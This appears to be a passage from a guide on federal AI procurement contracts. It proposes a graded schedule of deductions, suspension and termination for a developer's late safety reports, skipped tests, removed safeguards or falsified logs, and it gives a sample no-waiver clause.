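A small penalty that always applies can influence a developer more than a large one it thinks is unlikely. Suppose $6 million remains on a contract and the developer sees a 1% chance that a missing report will lead to termination. Its expected loss is $60,000. A guaranteed deduction of $50,000 for each month the report is missing would total more than that by the second month, and the agency would keep the model it needs.

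The illustrative schedule below uses the earlier example of a $500,000 monthly fee that includes $50,000 for safety reporting. It would replace the flat withholding of a month's fee in the shorter sample clauses, because if the contract set two different amounts for the same late report, the parties would argue over which one applied.

| Lapse | Grade | Consequence | If it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
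| A complete document arrives up to 5 business days late | Minor | Written notice that reserves the government's rights | The third such lapse in 12 months counts as major |
| A document is more than 5 business days late, or the developer misses the deadline to correct a rejected one | Major | Loss of $50,000 for each month or part of a month of delay, and an entry in the performance record | Formal notice of possible termination after two months |
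| The developer skips a required test, removes a listed safeguard or fails to apply a restriction on time | Critical | Suspension of use and of the entire fee, with a 10-day cure notice | Termination for cause and a claim for replacement costs |
| The developer knowingly submits a false result or an altered log | Critical | Suspension of use and of the entire fee, and referral to the agency's inspector general | Termination for cause and a possible False Claims Act case |

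The grades use the FAR's names for defects, but the contract sets the grade for each type of event, so nobody can downgrade a skipped test. The contracting officer also doesn't need AI expertise to choose the consequence, although proving that someone knowingly altered a log would take an investigation.

The deductions still have to reflect the value of the missing work or a reasonable estimate of the government's loss. Even then, a company with billions of dollars in revenue might treat $50,000 a month as a fee for skipping reports. That is why the schedule moves to formal notice after two months, and why the contract should state that a deduction does not cancel the duty. A short clause can cover this and make leniency a deliberate decision:

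> Each consequence in Attachment Q applies unless the contracting officer waives it in writing, with reasons, for a single lapse. A waiver, a delay in acting or continued payment does not excuse a later lapse. A deduction does not release the contractor from delivering the missing work.

Courts sometimes find that a party's conduct has waived even a clause like this, so the officer should still send a notice every time. An agency determined to keep a model in service can waive every consequence, but it would have to put its reasons in a signed document each time, and an inspector general or a congressional committee could later ask to see them.
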